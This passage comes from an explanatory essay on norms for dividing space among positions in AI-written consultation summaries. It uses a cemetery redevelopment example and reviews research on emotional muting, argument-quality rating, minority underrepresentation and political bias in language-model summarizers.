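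This would be bad for B, because its holders express their anger partly through their choice of words. A summary can turn "the council betrayed us" into "some residents raised concerns about past commitments" without changing the basic complaint. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that calmer summaries may benefit readers, but also that tone often conveys how important or urgent something is.

In *Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, February 2026), one AI model passed texts along chains of 100 steps. At each step, a fresh copy of the model received the text and was told to share the important parts with the next AI agent. The researchers wrote five social media posts about changing jobs, with the same facts but different levels of emotion, and a model rated each post's intensity from 1 to 7.

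| Original emotion | Rating at the start | Rating after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 2.30 | 1.06 |
| Low | 3.16 | 1.83 |
| Medium | 4.02 | 3.17 |
| High | 5.05 | 1.50 |
| Very high | 6.75 | 3.65 |

The two most emotional posts lost more than three points each, and the second most emotional post ended up below the second least emotional one. Anyone who used the final texts to judge who cared most would therefore have got part of the ranking wrong, which would not happen if an AI summarizer made every answer calmer by the same amount. When the researchers combined all five posts into one text, which is closer to what a consultation summary does, the gap between the most and least intense content shrank from 4.54 points to 1.29.

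The type of emotion mattered too. Posts expressing disgust nearly always lost it, and most of them became hopeful. After the 100 steps, 94% of angry posts were still angry, but this share fell to 59% when the model then rewrote the text for a human reader. For anxious posts, the same rewrite reduced the share from 96% to 27%, and most of those that changed became hopeful. Ghafouri and Ferrara suspect that the model treats being helpful to people as being positive. If so, the version written for the council would be most likely to make angry residents sound optimistic.

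The researchers showed participants either the original posts or the final versions. Those who read the final versions found them less genuine and felt they understood the author's feelings less well.

Neither study tested consultations. One used news articles, and the other used invented posts and a single model. A council is unlikely to pass its answers through 100 steps, although overall emotional intensity dropped quickly within the first ten. Language models also don't always mute emotion. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that models added emotional language, including words associated with positivity and trust, when they revised essays about self-driving cars. Revising an essay is a different task from summarizing one, but the result shows that a model's wording can overstate a writer's feelings as well as understate them.

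If one model reduces each answer to a short note and another divides the space by reading the notes, much of the evidence of intensity may already be lost. A council that wants to follow the intensity norm should either ask for ratings on the form or judge intensity from the original answers, then calculate each position's share before a model rewrites anything. Someone should then check the finished summary against the original answers, because B could get its full 91 words and its supporters could still come across as only mildly concerned.

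## More space for better-supported views

B's holders care more about the cemetery than anyone else, but that doesn't show the town should leave the graves alone. To judge that, the council has to consider their reasons. Did the town make a promise? Does the promise still bind the town after the people who received it have died? Could a housing shortage outweigh it? Under the reasons norm, a position gets more space if its holders have better answers to questions like these.

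### Weighing reasons instead of counting people

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas held that in a fair discussion, only the "unforced force of the better argument" should change anyone's mind, not threats, money or rank. In 1989, the American philosopher Joshua Cohen used this idea to build a theory of democracy in which free and equal citizens accept or reject proposals because of the reasons people give for them. Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson later argued that citizens and officials owe one another reasons for the laws they want to impose, because giving reasons treats people as able to think for themselves.

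On this view, a resident who explains why the town must keep its word wants the council to consider her explanation, but counting her as one of ten people who hold B records only which side she took.

Cohen accepted that even ideal deliberation might not end in agreement. People would then have to vote, but only after weighing the reasons. Because the council reads the summary before it decides, someone who agrees with Cohen could want the strength of reasons to determine how much space each view gets in the summary, and votes to determine the outcome.

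| Position | People | Argument rating | Words by headcount | Words with equal space | Words by argument rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: build | 60 | 0.5 | 240 | 100 | 71 |
| B: promise to families | 10 | 0.8 | 40 | 100 | 114 |
| C: green space | 25 | 0.6 | 100 | 100 | 86 |
| D: build with consent | 5 | 0.9 | 20 | 100 | 129 |

D is the smallest group, with a twentieth of the residents, but it now gets the most space, almost a third of the summary. A gets the least. The ratings could have come about, for example, because A's holders show that the town needs homes but ignore the promise, while D's holders explain how the town could build homes without breaking the promise.

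The number of people who support each view doesn't affect this calculation. If one more resident made a proposal that nobody else supported, and its argument was rated 0.9, the proposal would get 97 words and A would drop to 54.

### Three kinds of quality

Whoever assigns the ratings needs to know what makes an argument good. Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, surveyed theories going back to Aristotle and distinguished three kinds of quality:

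- *Logical* quality depends on the premises, which are the claims an argument starts from. They should be acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and, taken together, sufficient to support it.
- *Rhetorical* quality is how well the argument persuades its audience. Clear language, a suitable style, a credible speaker, emotional appeal and a sensible order all help.
- *Dialectical* quality is how much the argument helps to resolve the disagreement. It should be acceptable to the whole audience, contribute to a conclusion and answer the objections that people are likely to raise.

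An argument can be strong in one of these ways and weak in the others. "They looked us in the eye and promised" is rhetorically powerful, but its logic is weak until someone finds the promise in the council minutes, and it doesn't help resolve the dispute if it ignores the people who need homes.

Rhetorical quality is the worst fit for the norm's theory of fairness, because giving space on that basis rewards people for being persuasive whether or not they have a good case. But it is easy to measure by accident. Wachsmuth and colleagues discuss a dataset in which online workers chose the more convincing of two arguments, and conclude that the workers' choices reflect rhetorical effect.

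Theorists call premises "acceptable" rather than "true" because it is often unclear whether a premise is true. A premise is acceptable if its audience has good reason to believe it, so the same argument can meet this standard for one audience but not another.

### Ratings and comparisons

Wachsmuth and colleagues had three experts rate 320 arguments on 15 dimensions, including overall quality. The experts often disagreed. Chen and Eger (2025) report in *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* that agreement on emotional appeal and effectiveness was only 0.26 to 0.45 even for the pairs of experts who agreed most, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

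Experts may not be necessary. *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* (2020) notes that rating these dimensions is hard even for experts, but that online workers do comparably well. For the collection that Bar-Haim and colleagues used in their work on key points, IBM researchers asked online workers a simpler question, whether they would recommend that a friend use an argument unchanged in a speech, regardless of their own view of the topic. An argument's score rises with the share of workers who say yes, and arguments that matched no key point scored lower on average.

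Turning such scores into shares of a summary creates a problem, because the shares depend on the ratios between scores. An argument rated 0.8 gets 1.6 times as much space as one rated 0.5. But if the raters had expressed the same judgments on a scale from 1 to 5, the four positions would have scored 3, 4.2, 3.4 and 4.6, and the council would have got 79, 111, 89 and 121 words. The shares change only because the scales start at different points.

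Comparing arguments in pairs avoids this. Chen and Eger asked people which of two arguments they found more convincing, because earlier research had found such comparisons more reliable than separate scores. Wachsmuth, in *Assessment of the Quality of Argumentation*, a set of lecture slides, agrees that comparing is often much easier, though he adds that separate scores often work well. A standard method called the *Bradley–Terry model* turns comparisons into weights by assuming that

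chance that raters prefer i to j = w_i / (w_i + w_j)

where w_i and w_j are the weights of the two arguments. If B's argument has a weight of 0.8 and A's has 0.5, raters should prefer B's 62% of the time. Only the ratios between weights matter here too, so the council can use them directly to divide the space.

The raters also need to know which text to judge. If they rate every statement and take the average, a popular position may score low because many of its supporters wrote one careless line. If they rate only a position's best statement, large groups have an advantage. For example, if one statement in ten contains an excellent argument, a group of 60 will almost certainly include one, but a group of five has only a 41% chance.

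### Scoring arguments by what supports and attacks them

Rating statements one by one ignores how they bear on each other. An *argument graph* links each argument to the ones it supports or attacks. Each argument starts with a score between 0 and 1, and a formula adjusts that score based on the arguments that support or attack it.

One such formula, *DF-QuAD*, has three steps:

1. Combine the supporters' scores. Two supporters with scores a and b have a combined score of a + b − ab, and any further supporter joins the total in the same way.
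2. Combine the attackers' scores in the same way.
3. Compare the totals. Call the starting score v, the combined support s and the combined attack t. If s is larger, the final score is v + (1 − v)(s − t). Otherwise, it is v − v(t − s).

The proposal to move the cemetery, for example, has a starting score of 0.5. The supporting arguments are that the town is short of homes and that the site is close to the station. The attacking argument is that the town promised the families that the graves would stay. Each argument has a score of 0.2. The combined support is 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.04 = 0.36 and the attack is 0.2, so support exceeds attack by 0.16. The proposal's final score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.58.

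Now suppose someone searches the council minutes and finds no promise. This gives a new argument against the argument about the promise, which itself counts against the proposal. If the new argument also starts at 0.2, it lowers the argument about the promise only from 0.2 to 0.16, and the proposal rises to 0.60. That is a tiny effect for evidence that B's main claim may be false. If the new argument starts at 1, it reduces the argument about the promise to zero and raises the proposal to 0.68. Someone therefore still has to judge how good each argument is before applying the formula.

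When all arguments start with the same score, the result partly depends on how many there are. Suppose the people who hold C in the original example add three objections, about birds, shade and a place to walk. With four attackers at 0.2 each, the proposal falls from 0.58 to 0.38, even if nobody has considered whether the new objections are good. Large groups could exploit this by splitting their objections into several smaller ones, as they could under the equal-space norm.

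### How AI summaries changed the balance of two debates

In *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026), Cunningham, Cross and colleagues used DF-QuAD to check whether AI summaries preserve the balance of a debate. They used two European Parliament debates from 2006–2008, in which members discussed the numbered provisions of a proposal before voting on it. Two of Anthropic's Claude models, Sonnet and the smaller Haiku, summarized each debate. Haiku then built argument graphs from the debates and the summaries by deciding which arguments supported or attacked which others. Provisions had a starting score of 0.5, and all other arguments had a starting score of 0.2.

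A final score above 0.5 means a provision had more support than opposition, and a score below 0.5 means the reverse. The summaries preserved this direction for only 19% to 53% of provisions.

| Summary by | First debate: direction preserved | Second debate: direction preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet | 26% | 53% |
| Haiku | 19% | 47% |

The errors made proposals look better supported than they were. Seven sampled provisions from the second debate scored between 0.47 and 0.60 in the debate itself, but between 0.82 and 1.00 in Haiku's summary. One of them called for the EU to continue a program to improve regulation. It scored 0.47 in the debate, 0.54 in Sonnet's summary and 0.89 in Haiku's. Haiku's summary contained three arguments for the provision and one against, while Sonnet's contained five for and six against.

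Some of the failures may be less serious than they look. A provision that scored exactly 0.5 in the debate counted as preserved only if it also scored exactly 0.5 in the summary, so even a move to 0.52 counted as a failure. Haiku's support and attack labels matched human labels only 68% of the time in a separate test, although the human annotators sometimes disagreed with each other.

The formula may also exaggerate the change, because each argument affects the score less as the number of arguments grows. With 20 supporters and ten attackers at 0.2 each, a provision scores 0.55. If a summary keeps only four supporters and two attackers, the score rises to 0.62, although the ratio is the same. But this doesn't explain all the shift, since Haiku also dropped more opposition than support. In the second debate, the average share of arguments in favor rose from 50% to 65%.

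A common automatic check would not have revealed the problem. It measures how similar a summary is in meaning to its source, and all four summaries scored between 0.82 and 0.84. For the cemetery summary, a better check would be to list the arguments the residents gave for and against building, then see which ones are missing from the summary.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an argument's starting score could depend on how often people made it. This would make sense if the aim were to show how the debate went, but it would make space depend partly on headcount. A council that wants to allocate space by the strength of reasons would have to base the starting scores on the quality of the arguments.

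### Asking people which value is wiser

Argument graphs work best when people disagree about what follows from shared premises. The cemetery dispute is partly about which value should come first, and an argument that starts from one of those values can't easily settle that.

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) propose choosing the values that guide AI models by asking people directly which of two values is wiser in a given situation. They object to averaging values or choosing the most popular ones because people live in different circumstances and their values improve as they learn. An average would discard what those who have learned most could teach the others.

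First, a chatbot asks each participant what they pay attention to when they make a choice of the relevant kind, and keeps asking until it can describe a value on a short "values card". If someone offers a slogan such as "Abortion is Murder", the chatbot asks about meaningful choices they have made themselves. In one test question, a Christian girl considering an abortion asked for advice. Some participants cared about helping her make her own choice without imposing an agenda, while others wanted to help her find people with more wisdom and life experience.

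Participants then compare pairs of cards. One value is *wiser* than another in a situation if someone who learns to choose by the first no longer needs the second. This may be because the first clarifies what mattered about the second, or because it balances the second against other important values. The result is a *moral graph*, a network with links from each value to the ones people consider wiser in that situation.

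In the cemetery example, a holder of B might explain that they consider whether the town has kept its word to people who relied on it. A holder of D might consider whether the people a promise protects have agreed to change it. Some of B's holders may decide that D's value preserves what they cared about while allowing new homes. If so, D has a claim to more space, regardless of how many people held it at the start or how well they wrote.

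Klingefjord and colleagues tested the process with a representative sample of 500 Americans on three divisive questions. About 89% felt well represented, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if other participants hadn't chosen their value as the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest, although nobody had decided in advance who was an expert.

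These results show that people accepted the process, which matters for a norm based on respect, but not that the values at the top were wiser. The method also still counts people, since it relies on how many of them judge one value wiser than another. If A's 60 holders all say A's value is the wisest, D's advantage may disappear. The participants were discussing how an AI model should give advice, so they had less to lose than the families with graves in the cemetery. Klingefjord and colleagues say their approach isn't best suited to conflicts in which one side can win only if the other loses.

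### Can AI models judge arguments?

A council with thousands of answers will probably want an AI model to rate the arguments. Several studies have compared models' ratings with people's ratings or with formal scores.

In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) repeated four political experiments with ten models in place of people. In two of the experiments, participants had rated the strength of arguments for and against policies such as drilling for oil and tax cuts. The models' ratings were moderately related to people's in one experiment and almost unrelated in the other. When the researchers compared which side, if either, models and people rated as having the stronger arguments, no model agreed with people in more than half of the cases.

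But people's ratings are a doubtful standard, because one of the original experiments found that people rated arguments for their own party's side as stronger when the parties were far apart on an issue. A model that disagrees with those ratings may be less biased. People's own opinions usually moved toward the side whose arguments they rated as stronger. The models' opinions followed their ratings less closely, which counts more clearly against the models because it makes it less certain what their ratings measured. Most of the models were small or old, and stronger ones may be more consistent.

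Models can also miss how arguments fit together. In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) gave four models the text of debates, asked them to rank the arguments by strength, and compared the results with rankings from QuAD, the formula DF-QuAD developed from. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship, the models averaged 0.11 on short online debates. The average rose to 0.46 with worked examples that included step-by-step reasoning.

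Features unrelated to merit affected the models' accuracy. With simple instructions, the models came closest to the formula's ranking for the shortest quarter of arguments (0.42) and did much worse for the second-longest quarter (0.11). Their accuracy also varied with where an argument appeared in the debate. Reordering the arguments without changing which ones supported or attacked which generally made one model's ranking worse. The test used models from 2024. It gave all the arguments equal starting scores, so it measures how well models follow the structure of a debate but not whether they can recognize a good reason.

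A model's own opinions may influence its ratings too. In Carro, Mester and colleagues' *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), models debated 145 moral and other subjective questions. In repeated debates on the same question, the AI judge chose the same side about 85% of the time, even though different models were arguing. Carro and colleagues think this suggests that the judge's prior beliefs mattered, but some questions may also have one side that is easier to defend. When debaters took turns, the judge also clearly preferred whichever one spoke second, which is harder to excuse.

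The same study shows that judges can consider an argument good without finding it convincing. Models won more debates when they defended the side they already favored. But a different judge, GPT-5-chat, compared individual arguments and rated those that went against the writing model's own view as clearer and more relevant.

Tone may also cause errors. Chen and Eger had GPT-4o make arguments more or less emotional while keeping their content. In more than half of the cases, this didn't change which argument people found more convincing. When it did, emotion helped more often than it hurt in parliamentary debates, but hurt more often in a set of German arguments on topics such as health and finance. Models showed broadly similar patterns to people but were poor at predicting individual judgments. The five human annotators also rarely all agreed. If the council uses a single rater, human or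 AI, B's rating may depend on how that rater reacts to angry families.

### A preference for AI-written arguments

Residents can also use AI to write their answers, and AI judges tend to favor those answers. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI essays that made the same main argument. Two *reward models*, which score text by how likely people are to prefer it, favored the AI essay in 100% of debates. An AI judge that used Wachsmuth and colleagues' 15 dimensions favored it in 96%.

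The AI essays may have been better organized, and the study wasn't designed to establish which essays were better. But it shows that most of the AI's advantage came from how the essays developed the argument. When the same judge saw only a one-sentence version of each main argument, it favored the AI's in 63% of debates. A council could therefore reduce the advantage by having a model restate every argument in one sentence before anyone rates it, although this might also remove details that made the argument good.

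The quality judge also preferred common arguments to unusual ones. Among essays by people, in 62% of debates it favored arguments that several writers had made over those that only one had made. Common arguments might be common because they are good. But a council that chose the reasons norm to keep popularity from deciding how much space a view gets could find that popularity affects the ratings.

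### When people reject the starting point

Even a perfect judge of arguments would face a difficulty when people disagree about premises. Wachsmuth and colleagues give the example of an argument that the death penalty is wrong because everyone has a right to life, even murderers, and executing them violates that right. The argument is clear and its conclusion seems to follow, but some people reject the premise that everyone has a right to life, and improving the reasoning won't change that.

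The cemetery case has the same problem. B's argument is strong if a promise to the dead binds the town, but much weaker if promises matter only because of their effects on the living. A rater who gives B 0.8 has either taken a side on this question or guessed how many readers would accept the premise, which makes the rating depend on headcount again.

One reply is that raters can assume an argument's starting value is correct and judge the rest. They would then ask whether B's holders have shown that there was a promise, that it covers this case and that moving the graves would break it. This is a fair test of how carefully people have argued, and raters who disagree about the value could still agree on the result. But it doesn't show which value deserves more weight, because someone could argue flawlessly from a terrible premise and get a high rating.

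### Education and status

Ratings may also favor people who are used to arguing in public. In *Against Deliberation* (1997), the political scientist Lynn Sanders wrote that some citizens are better at putting their arguments in terms that listeners regard as rational, and that these citizens tend to be already advantaged. The philosopher Iris Marion Young similarly objected that the norms of deliberation favor formal, general and unemotional speech. To make room for other ways of speaking, Sanders proposed testimony, in which people tell their own story without having to argue for a shared conclusion, and Young defended storytelling and rhetoric.

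A nurse who writes "I work here and I can't live here" has given the council an important reason to build homes. But a rater who expects premises, evidence and answers to objections may score that comment lower than a retired lawyer's three neat paragraphs about property values.

Evidence from real discussions is mixed. In a two-day online deliberation among about 600 young Americans in 2021, men, white participants and those with more education than a typical college student made more arguments for or against the proposals than others did. But on the second day, which covered a climate jobs program and economic inequality, people with less education than the college students also made more arguments than those students did. And groups moved toward the views of their more advantaged members only about half the time. Status therefore seems to affect how much people argue more clearly than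 it affects whom they persuade. A summarizer that rewarded the amount or formality of arguments could give advantaged participants influence they didn't have in the discussion.

Interviews like those for the moral graph could help, because a chatbot can ask the nurse what she means and record a reason she hadn't spelled out. Reducing every argument to one plain sentence would help too. Neither fully answers Young, because a story about walking past empty plots after a night shift may lose something when a model turns it into a premise.

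### Better judgment and authority

The philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people judge political questions better than others, but denies that this gives them authority over everyone else. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he puts the objection this way: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Mill wanted to encourage minority opinions, but he also wanted to give educated people extra votes. Estlund replies that others can reasonably suspect the educated of sharing biases that outweigh the benefits of their education, even if nobody can identify those biases.

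This objection is weaker when applied to a summary, because extra words don't give anyone extra votes. The council can read D's 129 words and still side with A. But Estlund's question also applies to whoever assigns the ratings. If council members read only the summary, a rater who gives A 0.5 limits what they learn about the view of 60 residents, and those residents may never find out why. The council should at least publish the ratings and the criteria, and let people challenge them.

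### Choosing the best argument within each position

The writer can avoid much of this trouble by dividing the space by some other norm and using quality only to choose the arguments that fill each position's share. Under the headcount norm, A would still get 240 words, but the writer would use them for the strongest case its holders made, perhaps the nurse's difficulty in finding a home, and leave out weaker points about tidying up the site.

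Raters then compare arguments for the same conclusion, often based on the same value, instead of comparing a promise with a home. Someone who rejects that value can still say which argument uses it best. The council could also let each position's holders choose the arguments for it, which partly answers Estlund's objection, since nobody outside the group would decide how to present its view. The fairness theory still applies in part, because council members would see the best reasons on each side.

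Bias can still affect which arguments a model picks to represent a position. It may pick the most polished version of A's case over the nurse's version, or a common argument over a rare one.

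## What AI summarizers do when no rule is given

A council that has chosen one of the four norms still has to tell the summarizer to follow it. Many people paste in the answers and ask for a summary without naming a norm. Researchers can then check which norm, if any, the model's division of space resembles.

### DeliberationBank

One large test uses DeliberationBank, a dataset created for *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* The dataset includes 3,000 written opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions. Five questions had two sides, such as whether the government should accept more refugees, and five were open, such as how AI had changed people's lives.

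Language models then received sets of these opinions with a request for "an overall summary of the comments". The prompt included instructions not to mention the number of participants and to give any statistics as percentages, but no rule for how much space each view should get.

Five models wrote 750 summaries, and 4,500 other people judged them, with six people judging each summary. Each person first wrote their own opinion, then rated how well the summary reflected that opinion, how informative and neutral the summary was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. They also compared the summary with a second one.

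The researchers used 3,600 of these judgments to train a small language model as a judge. It reads a question, one person's opinion and a summary, then predicts that person's ratings of the summary on a scale from 0 to 1. They used it to score 18 summarizers, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, against every opinion in the input. Average scores across the four qualities ranged only from 0.55 to 0.62. Scores rose as the models received more opinions, then leveled off at about 100. In a separate check on two models, the order of the opinions made no consistent difference.

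To study minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about US tariffs and one about AI in people's lives. They asked participants whether their opinion differed from most Americans'. All the models represented the opinions of participants who said yes less well than those of the other participants.

The researchers also looked for unusual reasoning. They used software that places texts with similar meanings close together, and flagged the 10% of opinions with the fewest close neighbors. For tariffs, they did this separately among supporters, opponents and neutral participants, so an opinion had to be unusual for its own group. For AI, they first sorted the opinions into eight topics.

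| Group | Lower score on tariffs | Lower score on AI |
|---|---|---|
| People who said they were in the minority | Up to 0.08 | About 0.02 |
| People with unusual reasoning | About 0.03 | About 0.04 |
| People chosen at random | 0.001 to 0.002 | 0.001 to 0.002 |

The random groups were the same size as the groups with unusual reasoning, so group size alone doesn't explain the difference. The result also held across all ten original questions, where opinions with unusual reasoning scored 0.036 lower on average, compared with 0.001 lower for random groups.

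### Two kinds of minority

Few people belonged to both minorities. Of those who were in at least one, fewer than 10% were in both.

This makes sense because people had to guess what others thought. One participant who claimed to hold a minority view wrote that it was too early to tell whether the tariffs would help, which resembled many other answers. Another participant, who didn't feel outnumbered, argued that tariffs were good because they restarted conversations about race, though hardly anyone else made that argument.

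The overlap between people who felt outnumbered and people whose reasoning was unusual is close to what would be expected by chance. If the published overlap rates are shares of all 1,000 opinions, about 18 people were in both groups on tariffs, compared with about 12 if the two traits were unrelated. On AI, about 26 people were in both groups, compared with about 20. Knowing that someone feels outnumbered is therefore little help in predicting whether their reasoning is unusual.

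Neither method identifies minority positions, meaning views that few people hold. If the council sorted the cemetery answers by conclusion and flagged the most unusual tenth of each group, it would flag six of the 60 residents who want to build (A), three or four of the 35 who want to keep the cemetery, and at most one of the five who would build only with the descendants' consent (D). This would draw attention to residents with odd reasons for building, but not to D as a whole. Asking people whether they feel outnumbered could also miss small positions, because the ten residents who cite the promise to the families (B) may believe the whole town agrees with them.

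A council that wants to protect minority positions should therefore start by sorting the answers by position and counting how many people hold each one. It can then search the text for unusual reasons, which may need their own entry on the list of positions. The DeliberationBank researchers think summarizers overlook people who feel outnumbered because those people tend to write with less confidence or clarity, so someone could also reread hesitant answers to check that the summary includes their points. Giving extra space to everyone who claims to be in a minority would be a mistake, because people would soon learn to make that claim.

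The council could also show residents a draft and ask what is missing. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) describes a test of this approach with the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that writes statements for groups who disagree. Participants criticized the drafts, and the system included the minority's criticisms in its revisions. Opinions still tended to move toward the majority's view.

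### Proportional and excess shrinkage

*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites DeliberationBank as evidence that AI summaries often underrepresent minority views. It calls for summaries that preserve minority perspectives and match the distribution of people's preferences, but these aims can conflict. Under the headcount norm, D gets 20 words, which leaves no room for its reason. D's holders would probably feel less represented than A's, even though the summary followed the norm exactly.

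A small position can lose space in a summary in two ways. *Proportional shrinkage* means the position gets little space because few people hold it, and *excess shrinkage* is any loss beyond that. Someone who accepts the headcount norm has to object to excess shrinkage but not to proportional shrinkage, while a supporter of equal space would object to both.

DeliberationBank's scores can't separate the two, because they measure how well a summary captures one person's opinion, not how much space the opinion gets. To separate them, a researcher would have to count the people who hold each position and measure each position's share of the summary. If D got 20 of 400 words, the shrinkage would be proportional. If it got eight words, it would have 60% less space than its proportional share.

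The researcher should also repeat the test with a different mix of statements. The table shows how different patterns might look for one side of a two-sided question. The first two rows follow from the norms, and the numbers in the other two are illustrative.

| How the model divides space | Side has 10% of people | Side has 25% | Side has 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| By headcount | 10% of summary | 25% | 50% |
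| Equally | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Shrinks any small position too much | 3% | 15% | 50% |
| Disfavors this view at any size | 5% | 15% | 35% |

When a side is small, the last two patterns look much the same, and only the balanced test shows whether the model disfavors small positions in general or that side's view in particular.

A researcher who keeps the trained judge could use it to score a summary that someone has written to follow the headcount norm exactly. If minority opinions scored even lower in the model's summary than in that one, some of the shrinkage would be more than the norm requires. The judge may also give low scores to unusual or hesitant opinions however well a summary covers them, and the comparison would help with that problem too. The random groups can't rule out this bias, because most of the opinions in them are ordinary.

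The judge is also only moderately accurate. Its scores for how well a summary represented people had a rank correlation of 0.47 with people's own ratings, where 1 would mean perfect agreement on the order. GPT-5, given five examples, reached 0.37. The judge's correlation fell to 0.20 on two new topics, but the minority study used topics from the judge's training, so 0.47 is the more relevant figure.

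The gaps are small on a scale from 0 to 1 but look larger on the original five-point rating scale, where one point equals 0.125. The largest gap on tariffs is about 0.6 points, and the gaps on AI are about 0.2 points for people who said they were in the minority and 0.3 for people with unusual reasoning. Summaries probably serve these people somewhat worse, but the study doesn't show that their views get less than a proportional share of space.

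### Tests with a known mix of views

An older study came closer to the test described above. In *Bias in Opinion Summarisation from Pre-training to Adaptation*, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2024) gave nine early language models sets of 20 political tweets. Some sets were balanced, and others were 75% left-leaning or 75% right-leaning. A classifier, a program trained to label text, then marked each sentence of the summaries as left or right. The shares below are calculated from the bias scores Huang and colleagues report.

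| Input | Left-leaning share of tweets | Left-leaning share of summary, across models |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly left | 75% | 63% to 79% |
| Balanced | 50% | 50% to 64% |
| Mostly right | 25% | 45% to 60% |

When most tweets leaned left, the summaries were fairly close to proportional. When 75% of the tweets leaned right, right-leaning content made up only 40% to 55% of the summary. No single rule for dividing space by each side's size would produce both results. The models seem to have favored left-leaning content, and further training on summarizing tweets generally made this worse. The study tested versions of BART, T5 and GPT-2, which are far weaker than current models, so it is more useful as an example of method than as evidence about today's summarizers.

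A study from April 2026, *When Bigger Isn't Better*, tested how 13 newer models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families summarized news coverage of 181 events. Each event had at least one article each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. The basic prompt asked only for a comprehensive summary.

The researchers scored the same summaries in two ways. The *equal fairness* score is the difference between the largest and smallest shares of a summary's sentences given to any political leaning. The *ratio fairness* score measures how far the mix of leanings in the summary is from the mix in the articles. Lower scores are fairer on both measures, but the two often led to opposite conclusions about fairness.

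| Model | Equal fairness (rank out of 13) | Ratio fairness (rank out of 13) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.481 (1st) | 0.540 (12th) |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.496 (2nd) | 0.589 (13th) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.586 (10th) | 0.409 (1st) |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.613 (13th) | 0.420 (4th) |

The two models that came closest to equal space were the two furthest from proportional space. Across all 13 models, the correlation between the two rankings is about −0.7. Gemma 3 12B would therefore suit an editor who wanted equal space but not one who wanted proportional space.

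The conflict between the norms can't fully explain why the rankings disagree. For 75 of the 181 events, there were exactly three articles, one for each leaning, so both norms require giving each leaning a third of the summary. Some of the disagreement probably comes from how the researchers measured the two scores. For equal fairness, a classifier labeled each sentence separately, while for ratio fairness, they used its confidence about the summary as a whole.

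The results for balanced input are easier to interpret because headcount and equal space would both give each leaning 33% of the summary. When each leaning supplied the same number of articles, centrist views got only 4% to 22%, depending on the model, while right-leaning views got 38% to 66% and left-leaning views 25% to 54%. The low centrist share appears to be excess shrinkage, and it affected a group that was no smaller than the others.

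One possible explanation is that centrist articles often report what both parties argue. If a summary repeats those arguments, the classifier may label the sentences left or right even though the source is centrist. Researchers could check this by running the classifier on the centrist articles themselves and counting how often it labels them centrist.

Models given no rule showed different leanings in other tests. Li and colleagues found that most models favored certain groups, and that the favored groups differed between reviews, tweets and news. AI summaries also toned down anger in news articles and made European Parliament proposals look better supported than they were.

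The choice of model can also change which positions a summary lists. *When Models Disagree* (2026) compared models on 1,260 public comments about a US rule on what food stores must stock to participate in SNAP, the federal food aid program. Models that were about equally good at identifying whether comments were for or against the rule still organized them into materially different themes. A council that switched models could therefore get a different division of space, even if the norm stayed the same.

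### Telling a model which norm to follow

Putting the norm in the prompt helped only slightly in an early test by Zhang and colleagues. When they added their definition of fairness to the instructions, the share of GPT-3.5 summaries that left at least one group underrepresented fell from 51.1% to 47.5%.

*REFER* tested more specific instructions for the headcount norm. Five models summarized sets of eight product reviews or 30 political tweets. A third of the sets were balanced, and in the rest one side had 75% of the texts. The new prompt told the model to work out how many texts were on each side and then write a summary that reflected those numbers.

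Telling the model to count helped most when the prompt also told it to be fair or to think step by step, and it worked better with larger models. In one example, Llama 3 8B did not count as instructed and went straight to describing the reviews, while the 70B version counted first. Aghaebe and colleagues also warn that smaller models may struggle with the counting step. The fairest summaries came from prompts that gave the models the correct counts.

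For the cemetery, the council should therefore first count how many people hold each position and put the counts in the prompt. It could also state how many words each position should get, so that the model doesn't have to do the division. These experiments used models from 2024, and current ones are much better at following instructions. But supplying the numbers takes little effort and lets the council check them.

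When REFER's plain prompt asked only for a summary of the tweets, 66.4% to 66.7% of the models' summaries counted as unfair. Two thirds of the tweet sets were lopsided, so giving each side half the space every time would produce almost exactly this rate, because only the summaries of lopsided sets would be unfair. The models may have been following something like the equal-space norm, or the scoring method may have been poor at telling the two sides apart.

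Instructions had less predictable effects on the news summaries. One prompt in *When Bigger Isn't Better* told models to represent each article's viewpoint proportionally and not to "artificially equalise perspectives", and it listed each publisher's political leaning. It had mixed effects on ratio fairness and made the summaries resemble the source articles less. Shorter prompts that asked for balance or an unbiased summarizer generally improved ratio fairness, although neither mentioned proportions. Models may therefore not respond to a fairness instruction in the way its wording suggests.

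The researchers also had the largest model in each family choose the fairest summary from those its family had written. They told this judge to look for both equal representation of all viewpoints and emphasis that matched the balance of the sources. No summary can fully satisfy both when the articles are unbalanced, so such instructions leave the choice of norm to the model. The judge's choices improved ratio fairness for Gemma and equal fairness for Llama, but made little difference for Qwen.

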